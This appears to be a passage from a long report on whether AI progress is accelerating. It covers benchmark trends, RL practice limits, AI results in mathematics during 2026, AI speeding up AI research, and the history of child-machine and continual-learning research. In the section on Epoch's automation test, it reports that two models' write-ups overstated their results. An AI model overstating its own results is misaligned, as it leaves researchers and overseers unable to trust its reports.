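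Across the three measures where progress accelerated, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the exact shape of the acceleration is uncertain.

AI Impacts' method gives a rough estimate of the size of the jump. In scores that Epoch AI published earlier, the capabilities index rose by 11.4 points between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about five points a year. The full version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored another 12.3 points higher in December 2024. That gain took six months but would have taken almost two and a half years at the earlier rate, so o1 was about two years ahead of the trend. This is well short of the ten years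 that AI Impacts looked for in chess. The scores of the older models are uncertain by several points.

RL may not account for all of the acceleration. Companies started using more RL, longer written reasoning and more computing power per answer at about the same time, and the analysis can't separate their effects. Epoch AI's earlier estimate also dated the acceleration in its index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Either that date is slightly wrong, or something other than visible reasoning started the change, possibly RL in models that didn't yet reason at length.

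The lack of a speed-up on WeirdML V2, the exception, could mean that faster progress is limited to the kinds of task that companies use for RL. WeirdML V2 gives models few attempts and no tools, an unusual setting that companies haven't trained for. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did speed up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

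### METR's time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model with a *50% time horizon* of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however quickly the model itself works. Most of the tasks are in software.

METR first estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubled every seven months, or grew roughly 3.3-fold a year. Its 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, gave a doubling time of about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025 (roughly eightfold a year), and about three months for those released in 2025 alone (roughly 16-fold a year).

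The faster rate may be temporary if it comes from increasing RL. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for RL can use ten times as much without great difficulty. Once RL takes up half of the company's computing power, another tenfold increase requires much more computing power in total.

### No natural scale

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) objects that nobody has a scale for measuring acceleration in AI. No one has shown that a point on an AI index is the same amount of improvement wherever it falls, as a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer.

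Epoch's index, for instance, converts test scores into ability with an S-shaped curve. On a typical test, raising a score from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability, and raising it from 50% to 88% counts as two. These values depend on the curve Epoch chose, and Lewis notes that other curves can fit the scores equally well.

Time horizons seem more concrete because they are in hours, but the problem remains. Suppose four successive models have horizons of one, two, four and eight hours. Progress is accelerating if measured in hours, with gains of one, two and four, but constant if measured in doublings. Lewis points out that if ability were proportional to hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress from the beginning of AI to Opus 4.5.

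The two-year estimate for o1 also depends on the scale used, much as the size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump depended on the assumed trend.

Lewis also doubts that two measures confirm each other just because they agree. People design tests to distinguish between current models, so a change in the tests could shift the trend in several indices at once. The 2024 acceleration might be partly a shared error of this kind.

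Despite this objection, a higher score is still good evidence that one model is better than another, and the date on which a model first does a particular job doesn't depend on any scale. Changing the scale can straighten a curve with a sudden bend, but only if the new scale bends at exactly the level where reasoning models appeared. That would be a strange coincidence unless the tests changed at the same time. So something probably did change in 2024, but "two to three times faster" is a better description of how the indices rose than of how AI improved.

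### Practice that can be repeated cheaply

By June 2026, models had improved much more slowly at computer use (operating ordinary websites and programs) than at mathematics or programming, even though a program can easily confirm results such as whether an order went through. Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, published that month, that for RL to work well, a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a model can attempt it repeatedly, in parallel, from the same starting point.

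A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a piece of software, but they can't all try the same checkout page on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitation websites, but in mid-2026 this still took a lot of labour. Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once AI can build the copies itself. Patel also mentions other causes of the slow progress in computer use, such as a shortage of good visual training data.

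Karpathy had made a similar point in November 2025, in a passage Willison also quotes. Karpathy wrote that an AI can practise something only if it can start again, make many attempts, and have the results rewarded.

RL needs a lot of repetition because each attempt gives the model little information, often only a pass or a fail. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* contrasts this with pretraining, which gives a model something to learn from at every token.

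Patel's examples of skills that are hard to practise this way include building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. If DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had been six-month court cases, they would have taken about 2.7 million years in total. Running them at the same time would be faster but would still require millions of real cases. GRPO also compares several attempts at the same question, and nobody can hold the same trial 16 times to see which argument made the difference.

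This supports Cegłowski's premise about real time in fields such as politics and business. But the limit depends on how much experience the learner needs, so a large improvement in sample efficiency would weaken it.

AI companies hope to avoid the limit by training models on millions of checkable tasks. This practice is meant to produce general skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, that a model can use in situations it could never have trained on. Patel considers it an open question whether this will work. One reason for doubt is a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may do worse on long texts if they trained only on shorter ones. Patel admits to perhaps reading too much into the remark, but if skills don't carry over from short tasks to long ones, they may not carry over from office work to running a company.

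## Mathematics in 2026, and whether a gain in one field spreads

Mathematics suits RL with verifiable rewards unusually well because a program can check a formal proof without error, and thousands of agents can attempt the same problem at once. In 2026, AI systems went from making occasional discoveries to solving some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, the strongest recent example of rapid gains.

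*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post from 2 December, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, when they resolved at most four in any year.

An advantage of this count is that nobody chose the problems to suit AI. But papers mostly mention famous questions with precise statements, and the count weights them all equally. It also leaves out the work of inventing concepts and finding good questions, so a mathematician who founds a new field adds problems to the list without resolving any.

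### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. For a fluid of constant density, in suitable units, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force. The term (u·∇)u describes how the flow carries itself along, which can squeeze motion into ever smaller whirls. The term ν∇²u describes friction inside the fluid, which smooths out differences in velocity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. The prize rules allowed a counterexample with a smooth outside force.

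A rough calculation shows why the question was hard. Suppose a whirl shrinks to half its size and doubles its speed. The squeezing and friction terms both become eight times as large, so friction does not become relatively stronger at smaller scales. The whirl also needs only half as much energy, because the square of its speed is four times as high but its volume is an eighth. If each halving takes a quarter as long as the one before, infinitely many halvings take only 4/3 as long as the first. The speed could therefore become infinite in a finite time without using much energy. This is only a sketch, however, and a proof requires a flow that behaves this way while obeying the equations exactly.

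OpenAI published such a proof on 8 September 2026, for a fluid under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, and a computer checked it. If every agent worked the whole time, that adds up to about 100 years of continuous work.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a very difficult proof, but people had already worked out which direction to take. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with a lot of help from AI, that the speed can become infinite with no outside force.

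### The steps before the surge

In 2023 language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, as Patel recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). In 2024 two DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In 2025 AI models solved five of that year's six problems.

Olympiad problems have known answers, so many mathematicians doubted that this success would carry over to research. Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, told Live Science that none of these systems had ever produced anything interesting that mathematicians didn't already know.

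AI's first contributions to mathematical research were modest. A public website tracks the hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős left behind. From October 2025, AI tools helped to change the status of about 100 of them to solved, but Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* explains that the tools mostly found solutions already in the literature. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the site had changed from open to solved in the 20 months before that, some of them also because existing solutions were found.

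In spring 2026 an amateur, Liam Price, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 60 years, and it found a solution, according to Physics World. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture from 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Wiblin writes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that people had missed the answer partly because most experts believed the conjecture, so few tried to disprove it, and partly because the proof needed a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Human researchers adapted the technique within a week and disproved another major conjecture, The Decoder reports.

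Results then came faster. In July an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, and Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that it was "a big day". On 1 August OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems on which nobody had advanced the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI said each solution cost under $2,000 but didn't say how often it had spent that much and failed.

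With its next large release, on 6 October, OpenAI also disclosed how often its model failed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model produced results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it was given. About 63% of these results were full solutions, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of the problems. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing, without a swarm of agents.

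One of the October results concerned the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. These zeros lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis places all of them on the line at 1/2. The model proved that none lies to the right of 7/8 or, by symmetry, to the left of 1/8, which excluded a quarter of the strip. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a sliver that narrows with height. Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the full hypothesis. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the result as a four-page announcement with a formal proof of 17 million lines.

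### The size of the jump

Sizing this jump in years of earlier progress requires an earlier rate, and AI Impacts has estimated one for conjectures. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* examined notable conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that about half are still unresolved a century after someone proposes them. At that rate, the share of a list still open after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/100), and it falls to 68% after

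100 × log₂(1/0.68) ≈ 56 years

| Earlier rate | Time needed to resolve 32 of 100 problems |
|---|---|
| The best previous year (four problems) | 8 years |
| The average for 1992–2025 (fewer than one a year) | More than 34 years |
| Half of all conjectures per century | About 56 years |

The jump therefore equals decades of progress at the earlier rate, though probably not the 100 years that AI Impacts required for a large discontinuity. Long-open problems may be harder than average, in which case 56 years would be an underestimate.

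A discontinuity is supposed to come from a single advance, but several models from rival companies produced these results over half a year. The October release is a better candidate. Leech and colleagues report that it included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as most important. By the same formula, that is about 29 years of progress in one day.

The number of solutions can surge without an equally sudden change in skill. In McMurray's vocabulary simulation, a child who learned steadily began to pick up words much faster once they reached the level that most words on the list required. Open problems also differ in difficulty, and AI systems can attempt thousands of them at once. The Olympiad scores and the Erdős problems suggest that AI systems had been improving for years before they became good enough to solve famous problems. Falling costs would add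 to the effect, because a company that can afford one attempt at a problem this year may be able to afford a hundred next year.

But the earlier, smaller steps did not make the solution of the Jacobian conjecture easy to predict. It came less than a year after Buzzard remarked that AI had found nothing interesting.

### How far the gain spread within mathematics

The October results came from most broad areas of mathematics. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. The model that settled the unit-distance question in May was also an ordinary language model with no special training for mathematics. One system could work on both number theory and geometry, whereas AlphaZero needed a separate copy for each board game.

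It could also combine fields. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes finding this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

Counterexamples account for a minority of the gains, although Patel uses them as an example when suggesting that the gains are mostly in parts of mathematics where checking is easy. Counterexamples were 78 of the 372 October results (21%). Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

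Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on a more convincing limit. Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of study. The year's successes can't settle whether it can, because people had posed the problems in advance. Those successes have also had little effect outside mathematics so far. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected people who understood the ideas to find some.

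### The argument from uneven skills

Some people expect a jump because AI's abilities are so uneven. They think that by the time a system matches humans at its weakest skill, it will be far ahead of them at the others, so the first AI with no serious weakness will be superhuman at many things.

Suppose a job uses five skills, each scored so that a good human worker gets 1. An AI system scores 100 for recall, 50 for mathematics, 20 for programming, 1 for writing and 0.1 for judging what to do next. Developers then raise its judgement to 1. How much its work improves depends on how the skills combine:

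- If the weakest skill limits the result, output rises from 0.1 to 1. The system now does the job as well as a person, and its other strengths are wasted.
- If strengths can make up for weaknesses, output might follow the geometric mean of the scores. It then rises from 6.3 to 10, so the system was already superhuman and the change is small.
- If the job needs a minimum of judgement and the other skills count fully above that level, output jumps from nothing to 10.

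The argument for a sudden jump therefore depends on a threshold of the last kind. Such thresholds are plausible, since an employer can't leave a business to a system that makes one ruinous decision a month, however well it programs. But a human manager can supply the missing judgement in the meantime, which spreads the gains over a longer period and is one reason to share AI Impacts' doubts about the argument. The argument also can't be used to predict when the jump would happen, because the weakest skill could take decades to reach 1.

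Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, collected evidence in July 2026 on how poorly AI models performed at their weakest skills. In a simulated vending-machine business, the best models turned $500 into about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier. The designers thought a good human player could make over $60,000. The company Andon Labs also put AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The AI managed two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. After two months the café's bank balance had dropped from $18,000 to $2,000. Most new cafés run by people fail too, so the loss is weaker evidence of poor skills than the odd decisions are.

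Newer models have not removed the problem. In October Epoch AI gave six of them 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) sum up whether AI could automate the organisation as "not yet". They also report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty.

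AI is getting better at messy work as well as at games and proofs. Wiblin regrets that no test can show whether the gap between the two kinds of task is growing or shrinking, because there is no common unit for comparing a 20% gain in mathematics with a 20% gain in running a café.

### AI research as the route to everything else

AI might close these gaps by improving AI. A system good enough at AI research could discover the training methods its successors need to learn judgement, or to keep learning on the job. A gain in one narrow field would then spread to the others even if the original skill did not transfer. This would get around premise 6 of the argument from infancy.

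Patel thinks AI research suits current systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, so a proof nobody can follow only partly satisfies them. AI companies can use a better training recipe without understanding why it works. Much of their research also resembles what AI already does well in mathematics, which is to try a huge number of possibilities and connect ideas from neighbouring fields.

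How far this could speed up progress depends on what else research needs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of progress in AI software is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is the amount of research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. If C stays fixed, ten times as much labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it 12.6 times as fast. Extra researchers still help, but they increasingly have to wait for their experiments.

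### METR's visit to Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate of Anthropic's rate of improvement at 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so Lewis's objection that such indices have no natural scale applies here too. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), other ways of analysing the tests gave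 figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli argues that this is too high, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. After allowing for that, he puts AI's share below 50%. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the speed of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays fixed, but only twice as much if computing power doubles too.

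Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement is also becoming harder as models improve.

The assessment weakens an earlier reason for doubt. In July, Wiblin noted that Anthropic's index had jumped with its Mythos model and then seemed to return to the old rate, even though staff were using Mythos in their research. He suggested that Mythos was simply a much larger model. He based that reading on two data points two months apart, and METR's longer series shows faster progress since October 2025.

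### A discovery that AI failed to make

Epoch AI tested whether models could do a whole research project without people (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. They had never seen the human method, in which an AI system teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results.

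This doesn't contradict METR, because Anthropic's researchers choose the questions and judge the answers, while AI does much of the work in between. A company can work twice as fast this way without any model that could replace a researcher. But the strong form of the feedback argument, in which AI removes its own weaknesses, requires models that can do what these two failed to do. The test covered only one discovery, though, and in mathematics a similar inability to produce new ideas lasted less than a year.

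Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave evidence for both sides in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Kaplan wrote that better algorithms, more than larger training runs, have driven the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and outside estimates have typically been too high. If ideas matter this much, adding many artificial researchers could have a large effect. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and extra researchers do not supply it.

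Wiblin adds that research problems get harder as a field advances. An AI researcher told him that, with shared software, some tasks that took a year of a doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon. Yet the field needed improvements of that size just to keep progress roughly constant.

### Patel, Lambert and Erdil

Early in 2026 Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In June he was still arguing that RL works well only on tasks a model can repeat easily. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

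Patel replied to critics eleven days later in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). One reader who uses AI at work said it looked nothing like this in practice, and Patel largely agreed. He described GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. But it is also better than GPT-3 at basically everything, and Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as separated those two models.

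That progress took about six years, so Patel's forecast requires research to go six times as fast, while METR measured a doubling. By Greenblatt's formula, a sixfold speed-up with fixed computing power would require 26 times as much research labour. Companies could run enough copies of a capable artificial researcher to supply that labour, but the formula may not hold so far outside past experience.

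Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work in AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't exploit. Patel answered that good measures already exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters a new video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Methods that improve one measure often improve others. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also works for images.

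The ARC-AGI-3 games show why Wu's objection still matters. GPT-6 Astra learned most levels in fewer actions than people needed, which is close to one of Patel's proposed measures. But Patel says GPT-6 can't do a video editor's job. A model can do well on a sensible measure of general learning and still lack skills the measure was supposed to indicate.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts much of Patel's case. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large AI systems within a few years. He also thinks AI could automate pretraining research in two to three years, at least the choice of data and network design for the current kind of model. But he expects this faster research to bring mainly cheaper and more efficient versions of today's systems, not models "dramatically different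 in nature". He says models may never become superhuman in economically valuable ways outside mathematics and programming.

In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, ten years later than Patel's forecast. But he also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, a little over two years after the debate was published.

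Patel and Lambert agree about how good AI will become at the measurable parts of AI research, but disagree about whether faster progress on those parts will also produce abilities that are hard to measure, such as judgement and learning on the job. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described how the sceptics could be right. Each new model amazes people, then its remaining weaknesses become obvious and hold it back, and this cycle might repeat more often than anyone expects. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, thought a permanent failure to generalise was unlikely, because RL already improves models at tasks outside their training.

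Past progress partly supports Patel's premise. Research aimed at text prediction and checkable problems has made models better at nearly everything, including running a simulated shop, but some skills have improved more slowly than others, and a forecast for 2030 depends on the slowest. Wiblin would change his view substantially if AI-run shops like those of Andon Labs started to make a profit while competing with humans.

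## Machines designed to learn as a child does, from Turing to 2026

From birth, children learn as they act, which language models still can't do in any lasting way. Since the 1940s, some researchers have wanted to build a machine that starts out like a child and let it develop. If this worked, a single learner could gain general intelligence through its own experience, as Sutton's version of the infant analogy predicts.

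### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing described a machine that would learn as a child does in a 1948 report and again in his 1950 paper. Proudfoot explains in *Child machines* that Turing wanted to begin with an *unorganised machine*, made of standard parts connected largely at random. He thought an infant's cortex was a machine of this kind, and that training could organise it into something like a universal machine, which can carry out any calculation that a person can do by following rules.

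Turing hoped for a "snowball effect", in which the more the machine had learned, the easier it would be to teach it more. Suppose the first lesson takes ten hours and each lesson makes the next one 1% shorter. The hundredth lesson then takes 3.7 hours and the thousandth less than two seconds. In practice, other limits, such as the time it takes to present a lesson, would keep lessons from getting that short. But such a learner would still seem slow for a long time and then very fast, even though each lesson helped only a little.

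Turing made one attempt to train such a machine. Its program was incomplete, and it filled the gaps with tentative instructions, which a "pain" signal cancelled and a "pleasure" signal made permanent. No suitable computer existed, so he relied on "paper machines", people who followed the rules with pencil and paper. The machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. He called the result disappointing and admitted that his method was not much like teaching a child.

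Turing also saw that reward and punishment carry too little information. He joked about a child who had to learn a poem by asking yes-or-no questions, with a blow for every "no". Finding one letter out of 26 takes up to five such questions, so a poem of 1,000 letters could take 5,000. He therefore wanted other, unemotional ways of communicating with the machine. Patel complains of a modern version of this problem, in which a language model gets only a pass or a fail for a long piece of work.

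In 1951 Anthony Oettinger wrote a working program that he described as a child machine. It imitated a small child sent shopping, and could learn only which shops stocked which goods, so that it could go straight to the right one next time.

### Artificial babies

Turing guessed that programming an adult mind would take 60 programmers 50 years. *Learning like a baby* (Guerin, 2011) surveys attempts to start with an infant's mind instead, a field known as developmental AI. The field's main aim was to give machines common sense. Engineers had tried to write down everyday knowledge by hand, but the resulting programs worked only in narrow domains. A program that formed its own concepts might do better.

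The idea attracted little attention until the late 1980s, when Gary Drescher simulated a baby with a hand, an eye and a mouth on a seven-by-seven grid. Drescher based the program on the psychologist Jean Piaget's theory that infants build knowledge out of *schemas*. Each schema in the program consisted of a context, an action and an expected result. For example, the program learned that if its hand was in front of its mouth, moving the hand backwards would make it touch the mouth.

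A new schema contained only an action. The program tried the action many times, recorded what tended to follow, and added a condition to the schema's context if this made its predictions more reliable.

Some objects in this world moved by themselves, so grabbing in the same place only sometimes worked. To handle this, the program created what Drescher called a *synthetic item*, which switched on when a grab had recently succeeded and off when grabbing stopped working. None of the baby's senses provided this information directly. This was a small step towards the idea that an object is there even when nobody is touching it, which five-month-old infants already seem to have.

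The method could not handle a larger world because it added one condition at a time, kept every intermediate schema, and had to check all of them at every step. If a context can require each sensor reading to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, ten readings give 3¹⁰ or 59,049 possible contexts, and 100 readings give about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Guerin thought the basic ideas were promising, but judged the grid too simple for a program to learn common sense in, and the program too inefficient for a more complex world.

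In 2004 Harold Chaput reproduced Drescher's results within a fixed amount of memory, by making schemas compete for space and learning one level of abstraction at a time. Chaput also used the method on a robot that picked up objects. The robot learned that an object it had just turned towards was often slightly off-centre, and that it should turn twice before moving forward. But to save computation, the program froze each level once it was stable, so unlike a child, it could no longer correct its basic concepts.

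### The argument that reward is enough

In 2021 David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, wrote *Reward is enough* with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton. Their example is a squirrel rewarded only for avoiding hunger. To earn that reward, the squirrel has to recognise nuts, climb, remember where it has buried food and deal with other squirrels. They proposed that every ability associated with intelligence, including language and social skill, can be understood as a means of earning reward. They also conjectured that a powerful enough RL system in a rich enough environment would develop general intelligence without designers adding each ability separately.

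This explains why such a system might become general, but is little help in judging whether anyone could build one. Natural selection also produced general intelligence, by favouring traits that helped organisms survive and reproduce, and it needed hundreds of millions of years. Silver and his co-authors gave no guarantee about how much experience their learner would need. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, since almost any ability could help an animal in some environment.

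Other critics object to the use of a single number. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 with *Scalar reward is not enough*, which argues that intelligent behaviour often has to balance several goals. Suppose a kitchen robot can choose between three routines, scored for cleanliness and for quiet:

| Routine | Cleanliness | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Scrub all night | 10 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 |
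| Clean gently | 4 | 4 |

If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, gentle cleaning always earns 4, while the better of the other two routines earns at least 5, so no choice of weights will make the robot clean gently. Using the lower of the two scores as the reward would make it clean gently, so a single number can still work here. But someone has to find the right formula and change it when the household's priorities change.

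In 2021, David Abel and colleagues, including Precup and Singh, proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the present situation and action. Suppose a robot visits two rooms and should turn the same way in both, either left twice or right twice. Left–left and right–right together include one left and one right turn in each room, as do left–right and right–left, so the two pairs earn the same total reward. The two consistent routines therefore can't both earn more than the two inconsistent ones. Letting the robot remember its first turn solves the problem, but the designer must then work out in advance what it needs to remember.

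### Where to start: experience or text

Silver and Sutton turned the hypothesis into a forecast in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that AI was running out of good human data, and that such data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. They predicted that future agents would learn from streams of experience lasting months or years, with rewards based on the consequences of their actions instead of a person's judgement beforehand. For example, people who eat a cake can say whether they enjoyed it, whereas an expert who only reads the recipe may reject a good one.

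DeepMind's AlphaProof was trained on about 100,000 human proofs before it generated 100 million of its own. This shows how much a learner can add by itself, but also that starting with human work helped.

In the title of the September 2025 interview, Patel wrote that Sutton thinks language models are "a dead end". Sutton didn't use those words in the interview, but he told Patel that starting without a goal was "starting in the wrong place". He argued that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, not what will happen if it acts. In his view, ordinary conversation provides no feedback on which reply was right, so the model can't test what it has learned.

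Patel replied that imitation could still give RL some right answers to start from. Sutton granted that starting from human knowledge need not do harm. But he said that in practice researchers become attached to that knowledge, and then lose to others whose methods learn from experience and make better use of computing power. AlphaZero is one of his favourite examples of this.

A great deal of evidence for Patel's view has appeared since then. Companies applied RL to pretrained language models, which then solved famous mathematical problems and learned unfamiliar games. Sutton had already treated mathematics as a separate case in the interview, because a system can compute what follows from a step in a proof but has to discover what follows from an action in the world. The games are harder for him to explain because the models worked out the effects of their actions as they played, although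 their weights did not change.

The disagreement is narrower than the interview suggests. In the podcast published by Sequoia Capital, which has invested in Oak Lab, Sutton's co-founder Khurram Javed said developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, but he objects to stopping learning when people start to use the model. Sutton called language models an amazing breakthrough that amounts to perhaps 20% or a quarter of intelligence.

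### Why networks forget

Continuous training alone isn't enough, because a network can lose old skills as it learns new ones. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to single-digit numbers and then to add 2, much as a school might. As it learned the second set of sums, it lost the first, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

It happens because the same weights serve many purposes. Suppose a network predicts how loud a rattle will be by adding two weights. The first counts whenever the rattle moves and the second only when it also hits a table. The network has learned that a shaken rattle has a loudness of 1, so the first weight is 1 and the second is 0. It now hears a rattle hit a table with a loudness of 3. Its prediction was 1, so the error is 2, and it changes each weight by

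step size × error

If both step sizes are 0.5, both weights rise by 1. The network then predicts the new sound correctly, but predicts a loudness of 2 for an ordinary shake. If the first step size is 0.01 and the second 0.99, the weights become 1.02 and 1.98. The network still predicts 3 for the new sound, and its prediction for an ordinary shake hardly changes.

Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable", and separate step sizes like these are half of his proposed cure. The network would have to learn for itself which weights to protect. Common training methods already adjust step sizes automatically, but they don't seem to do it well. *Position* (2026), which argues that RL systems should keep learning after release, cites a finding that two of these methods, RMSProp and Adam, chose unsuitable step sizes even in a simple continual problem.

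Companies usually keep a model from forgetting by training it on old and new data together. The coding tool Cursor updates one of its models with large batches of data from many users. Javed accepts this as continual learning, but points out that it won't help someone who wants to teach a personal copy of a model something nobody else needs.

### Why networks stop learning

A network can also lose its *plasticity*, the ability to learn new things, even when forgetting is acceptable. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, tested this with long sequences of tasks in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024).

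Their main test used ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. They paired up 1,000 kinds of picture, which gives almost half a million possible tasks, such as telling cats from houses. They trained the network on 1,200 pictures for each task, tested it on 200 others, and moved on to a new pair. The tasks did not get harder, so falling scores meant the network was becoming worse at learning.

In a second test, the network had to distinguish 5 kinds of picture, then 10, and so on up to 100. Telling more kinds apart is harder, so at each stage the researchers compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same pictures. In a third test, a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, learned to walk by RL while the friction of the floor changed every two million steps. The researchers repeated this test with constant friction.

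| Test | Standard training | With continual backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of pictures | Up to 88% correct on early tasks, but close to or below a very simple network by the 2,000th | Kept its ability to learn |
| 5 to 100 kinds of picture | Better than a new network at first, 5% less accurate by the end | No loss |
| Ant, changing friction | Good until the first change, then worse and worse | Little or no loss |
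| Ant, constant friction | Improved for 3 million steps, failed every attempt after 20 million | Kept improving for 50 million steps |

The most surprising result is that the ant failed even on an unchanging floor, like a toddler who practises on one carpet until it can no longer walk. The ant's own behaviour kept changing what it experienced.

Many units in the networks had stopped responding to almost any input, and others had become near copies of each other. A network begins with random weights, so its units do many different things. Ordinary training gradually reduces this variety.

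*Continual backpropagation* puts some of it back. Backpropagation is the standard way to work out how each weight should change to reduce an error. The new method adds these steps:

1. After each update, it estimates how useful every unit is. It multiplies the size of the unit's output by the total size of its outgoing weights, and keeps a running average.
2. It ignores units that are too new to have proved themselves.
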